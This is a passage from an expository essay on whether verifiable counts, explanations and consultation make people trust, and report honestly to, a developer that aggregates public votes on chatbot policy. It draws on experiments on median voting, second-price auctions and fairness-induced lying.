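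People may also care who does the checking. In an online experiment in China, 978 people imagined that an AI system would calculate their welfare payment and that staff would confirm it. The researchers varied who had to answer for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and to whom (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each person rated three randomly chosen combinations on seven-point scales.

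People trusted the arrangement about 0.3 points more when the officials had to answer for the decision than when the developers did. They trusted it 0.12 points more when citizens held those responsible to account than when political leaders did, and 0.18 points more than when experts did. The researchers had expected people to trust oversight by experts more than oversight by citizens, because experts can understand a technical system. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government. If so, people elsewhere might prefer experts.

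These effects are small, perhaps because nothing went wrong in the scenario. They may still be larger than they would be in practice. The researchers excluded 578 of the 1,672 participants, more than a third, because they could not correctly say who was accountable to whom just after reading the scenario. People who skim an official letter are unlikely to be more attentive than those participants were.

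The preference for citizens also shows that closer scrutiny may not make a process seem more legitimate. A panel of citizens might reassure the public more than a panel of experts but miss errors the experts would have caught. The city could let citizens choose the experts and question them, but the experiment did not test this arrangement.

### Votes on AI systems

Even a perfect count would show participants only part of what a developer did with their votes. Outsiders can recalculate each statement's score from the data Anthropic published after its public constitution exercise. But they can't tell from the data alone whether the data are complete, whether Anthropic trained the model on the resulting constitution, or whether the training had the intended effect.

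Testing the finished model gives some evidence of whether the rule was applied, but not conclusive evidence. If participants voted for truthfulness and the chatbot makes a false statement, the developer may have ignored their principle, or followed the announced method and got a poor result from training. Participants who see only the chatbot's answers can't tell which happened.

None of the experiments on AI aggregation rules described so far tested whether being able to check the count changed participants' beliefs. It is therefore unknown whether a receipt would make losers more willing to accept a chatbot policy, or how many of them would use the receipt.

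Researchers could test this by holding votes on a chatbot policy and secretly altering some ballots in half of those votes. Some participants would get a receipt they could check, some only a statement that an auditor had approved the count, and the rest neither. Afterwards, participants would answer separate questions about whether the rule was fair, whether the organisers had followed it, and whether they accepted the result. A useful receipt, like a good explanation, would raise trust in the honest votes and lower it in the altered ones.

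## Perceived fairness and honest reporting

People who doubt that an operator will follow its announced rule may stop telling it what they really want. If enough of them do, the result will be wrong even if the operator counts honestly. People may also misreport because they have been treated unfairly and think this justifies lying. An operator can reduce distrust by proving that it follows the rule, but that may not stop people who feel wronged from misreporting.

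### When suspicion makes exaggeration pay

Suppose five people report how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer announces that it will use the median. One of them, Dana, cares only about getting a result as close to 8 as possible. If she trusts the developer, she can't do better than report 8. When the median is below 8, reporting 10 doesn't change it. When her 8 is the median, reporting 10 can only move the result away from what she wants.

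If the developer secretly uses the mean, exaggerating helps Dana, because every report moves the mean. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the others will report 2, 4, 6 and 7, and a 20 percent chance that they will report 2, 4, 9 and 10.

| Others' reports | Chance | Median if Dana reports 8 | Median if she reports 10 | Mean if she reports 8 | Mean if she reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
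| 2, 4, 6, 7 | 80% | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 2, 4, 9, 10 | 20% | 8 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Let s be the probability, in Dana's opinion, that the developer will use the mean. Reporting 10 would bring the mean 0.4 points closer to 8 in both cases, so her expected gain is 0.4s. If the developer keeps its promise, reporting 10 costs her one point in the less likely case, so her expected loss is 0.2(1 − s). Exaggeration pays when

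0.4s > 0.2(1 − s), which means s > 1/3

Dana should therefore exaggerate if she thinks the chance that the developer will switch rules is more than one in three, even if she understands the median perfectly.

The threshold depends on how likely Dana's report is to affect the median. If the chance of the second case is q instead of 0.2, exaggerating benefits her when s > q/(q + 0.4). With q at 5 percent, the threshold falls to one in nine. If she is certain that the median will be below 8 whatever she reports, any suspicion is enough to make exaggerating worthwhile. People with unusual views therefore have the least reason to be honest with a developer they distrust.

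Their incentive to exaggerate also depends on what they suspect. If Dana thinks the developer has already chosen a policy and will ignore every report, she expects to gain nothing by exaggerating.

Distrust can lead people to misreport what they want, which can make the result worse even when the developer keeps its promise. Suppose the five people want 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Honest reports would give a median of 6. If they are all sure that the developer will use the mean, their best reports are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, which have a mean of 6. But if the developer takes the median as promised, the result is 10. Four of the five are then worse off than if everyone had been honest, and Dana, who wants 8, is no better off.

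### Misreporting without distrust

People often misreport under a median even when they have no reason to doubt the count. In an experiment by Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, 135 students in groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100. Each student received an ideal number and earned more the closer the result came to it. On average, votes were 20.3 points from the student's ideal number under the mean and 12.5 under the median. Dropping the highest and lowest votes before taking the mean reduced the average distance only to 19.5.

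Under the median rule, the student with the middle ideal voted an average of 2.8 points away from it, while the two students with the most extreme ideals voted 18.6 points away from theirs. Those two could seldom change the result in their favour, so they lost little by voting carelessly.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found even less honesty when 120 people divided a budget among three projects. Under the mean, 6 percent of votes were honest. Under a version of the median adjusted to fit the budget, 19 percent were honest, although honesty was a best strategy for most participants. About 60 percent of the votes under this rule were as good for the voter as any other vote, assuming everyone else was honest, so many participants misreported without harming themselves. Some said that when they did not know what the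 others wanted, they had "tried to irritate the others".

Other people misreport because they don't understand that honest reporting is in their interest. Rees-Jones and Skowronek recruited medical students who had recently ranked hospitals in the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors to American hospitals. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23 percent submitted untruthful rankings. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that participants may also understand the claim that honesty is in their interest but not believe it. They are sometimes right, since the matching program once made this claim about an earlier algorithm for which it was false.

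Confusion and distrust need different remedies. A clear account of why the median rewards honesty may help someone who thinks exaggeration works under any rule. Dana already knows why, but she doubts that the developer will use the median, so evidence of an honest count would help her.

Some procedures might reduce both misunderstanding and distrust. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), which studies misunderstanding, cites work by Bó and Hakimov in which people chose more honestly when a procedure repeatedly asked for their favourite among the options still available. In school admissions, similar procedures can also make it easier to detect when an authority breaks its rule. If such a procedure made people more honest, researchers would still need to find out whether people understood it better or trusted it more.

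### A seller who can break the rule

An auction experiment comes closer to isolating distrust. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A buyer who thinks an item is worth 80 should bid 80, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If the other bid is 50, she pays 50 and gains 30. But a dishonest seller could claim that the other bid was 80 and charge her 80, so she would gain nothing. If she had bid 60, the seller could have charged her at most 60.

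In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) put people into new groups of two buyers and one seller for each of ten rounds. In some sessions, the seller had to follow the second-price rule. In others, everyone read the same rule but knew that the seller could charge the winner any amount up to her bid, and the winner never saw the other bid. A third set of sessions used a first-price auction, in which the winner openly pays her own bid and so has reason to bid less than the item is worth to her.

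| Auction | Average bid per token of true value |
|---|---|
| Second-price, rule enforced | 1.01 |
| Second-price, seller can secretly break the rule | 0.83 |
| First-price | 0.74 |

When sellers could cheat, bids fell about two-thirds of the way to the level of the first-price auction. Buyers were right to be suspicious, since only three of the 48 sellers never overcharged, and on average sellers took 60 percent of the extra money they could have taken.

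Confusion can't easily explain the drop from 1.01 to 0.83, because all the buyers had passed a quiz on their instructions and both groups had read the second-price rule. But confusion does seem to have affected individual bids. Even with the rule enforced, only 18 percent of bids exactly matched the buyer's true value, and 39 percent were higher. The average of 1.01 looks like honest bidding partly because high and low bids cancelled out.

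The rule had some effect even though it was not enforced. In another version, sellers had the same freedom but the instructions stated no rule, and bids fell to 0.75 while sellers overcharged more. Buyers seem to have realised that some sellers dislike breaking a stated rule, even when nobody can catch them.

The experiment shows that distrust can change what people report under a rule that rewards honesty. However, the buyers knew that the seller could cheat, whereas chatbot users would have to guess. An auction also gives an item to one person. In a vote on a policy that binds everyone, each person has less at stake and less influence, and might not bother to calculate as Dana does.

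### Feeling entitled to lie

Many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them, and a designer can use this. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes mechanisms that explicitly ask for the truth from equivalent ones with neutral labels, where no answer counts as a lie. By this reasoning, Dana might be more honest if the ballot asked "What level of caution do you want?" than if it asked her to pick a number.

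Suppose Dana dislikes lying as much as she dislikes a result c points further from her ideal. She then gains from exaggerating only when s > (0.2 + c)/0.6. If c is 0.1, her threshold rises from one-third to one-half. If unfair treatment makes her feel justified in lying, c may fall to zero and the threshold may return to one-third, even though she trusts the developer as much as before.

In *Fairness and Cheating*, Houser, Vetter and Winter (2010) tested whether unfair treatment makes people more willing to lie. They recruited 502 people, mostly Munich students, for a dictator game, in which one person divides €8 and the other has to accept the division. The 251 receivers saw how much their partner had given them and rated how fair this was. Everyone then flipped a coin in private and earned €1 for reporting heads or €3 for reporting tails. Lying couldn't affect the partner, and nobody could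 detect it.

The researchers could estimate how many people had lied, but could not tell who. If everyone is honest, about half will report tails. If a share γ always reports tails and the rest are honest, the share reporting tails is γ + (1 − γ)/2, so γ is twice the share reporting tails, minus one.

| Receivers | Number | Reported tails | Estimated share who would lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received nothing | 96 | 82.3% | 64.6% |
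| Received €2 | 75 | 70.7% | 41.3% |
| Received €4 or more | 80 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Felt unfairly or rather unfairly treated | 94 | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| Felt fairly or rather fairly treated | 157 | 73.2% | 46.5% |

People who received nothing might have lied to make up for low earnings, not because they felt wronged. To check this, Houser and colleagues gave another 238 people similar amounts at random, so no partner was responsible for what they got. Low pay alone did not seem to make people lie. The estimated share of liars was 41.3 percent among those who got the least, 52.1 percent in the middle group and 36.0 percent among those who got the most.

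The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The working paper gives p-values of 0.0038 for the gap in lying between receivers who got nothing and the rest, and 0.0078 for the gap between those who felt unfairly treated and those who felt fairly treated. These figures match a test that treats the estimated shares of liars as if the researchers had observed them directly, which doubles the gaps without doubling the margin of error. Comparing the shares who reported tails gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.12. In the paper's regression, the effect of receiving nothing was also significant only at the 10 percent level.

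Later experiments in which people could not lie for their own gain give less support to the idea that unfair treatment makes people less honest. *The effect of experiences of fairness on honest behavior* (Zhang, Yin and Wu, 2024) found no significant effect among 267 students when the lies earned money for charity, though the students only imagined the unfair division. In the three experiments in *Dishonest helping and harming after (un)fair treatment* (Leib, Moran and Shalvi, 2019), people could lie to raise or lower the pay of the person who had divided the money. Lying to help that person was common whether the division had been fair or unfair. Resentment may therefore make people more willing to lie for themselves without making them less honest in general.

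Any single experiment in this field warrants caution. The Conversation's *Does entitlement make you more likely to cheat* describes a failure to replicate a related, well-known claim that winning makes people cheat by making them feel entitled.

Most of these experiments also concern distributive justice, since people resented how the money was split. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, come closer to studying procedure. In one condition, they randomly chose half the workers to be paid by relative performance and paid the others nothing. The unpaid workers later destroyed more of their innocent co-workers' earnings than workers in the control conditions did. However, the experiment measured destruction of earnings rather than misreporting, and the unpaid workers could have resented their outcome as well as the procedure.

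The same effect might also appear in tax returns, because people report their own income and can gain by lying. Houser and colleagues cite an experiment by Spicer and Becker (1980) in which people tried to evade tax more often when their tax rate was above average. That unfairness, too, concerns who pays what. The participatory budgeting trial and the laboratory tax experiment described earlier gave people a say, with mixed results, but measured how much people paid, not whether they declared their income honestly.

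Resentment should lead to less lying under a median rule that people trust. Even if Dana has no scruples about lying, she loses by reporting 10 when s is zero. In the coin experiment, by contrast, every lie paid €2. A city that asks parents how many hours they work has a similar problem, because a parent who overstates her hours gains points unless someone checks.

### Whether better procedures produce honest reports

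None of these experiments tested whether voice, an explanation or a way to check the count changes how honestly people report their preferences when a rule combines those preferences into a policy. The closest evidence on each of the three comes from other settings.

Houser and colleagues describe a 1990 field study by Greenberg that bears on the effect of explaining a decision. A company temporarily cut its workers' pay, and theft rose substantially at a site where workers thought the cut was unfair, but not at a site where managers carefully explained the reasons for it. Other differences between the sites could account for this, but a strength of the study is that the workers had real wages at stake.

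People may also report more honestly when an authority explains how it checks their reports. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, paid participants more for reporting higher numbers from a private random draw, with some risk of detection and a fine. When a machine checked the reports, participants told bigger lies if they did not know how the checks worked. When they did know, it made no significant difference whether a human or a machine did the checking. However, participants learned only how the authority would check on them, and Dana needs a way to check on the authority.

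The auction experiment is the best evidence on verification, since bids were much closer to buyers' true values on average when the seller had to follow the rule. But the experimenters enforced the rule themselves and gave buyers no way to check the price. Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers publish the two highest bids, which would let the winner check the price, but they did not test this.

Voice might also affect honesty indirectly, because people often think better of an authority that has heard them. Consulting Dana about the rule might therefore make her less suspicious, but it would change her report only if her suspicion fell below the threshold. A fall from 40 to 30 percent would be enough, even though a larger fall from 80 to 50 percent would not. An experiment could therefore find that consultation raises average trust a good deal but hardly affects honesty, or that it hardly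 raises trust but affects honesty a good deal.

Dana could also lose by becoming more trusting. Suppose a courteous consultation reduces her suspicion from 50 to 20 percent, so she reports 8, and the developer then uses the mean. In the more likely case, the result is 5.4 instead of the 5.8 it would have been if she had stayed suspicious and reported 10. If the developer had to publish all five reports, she could check that hers was included and calculate the median herself.
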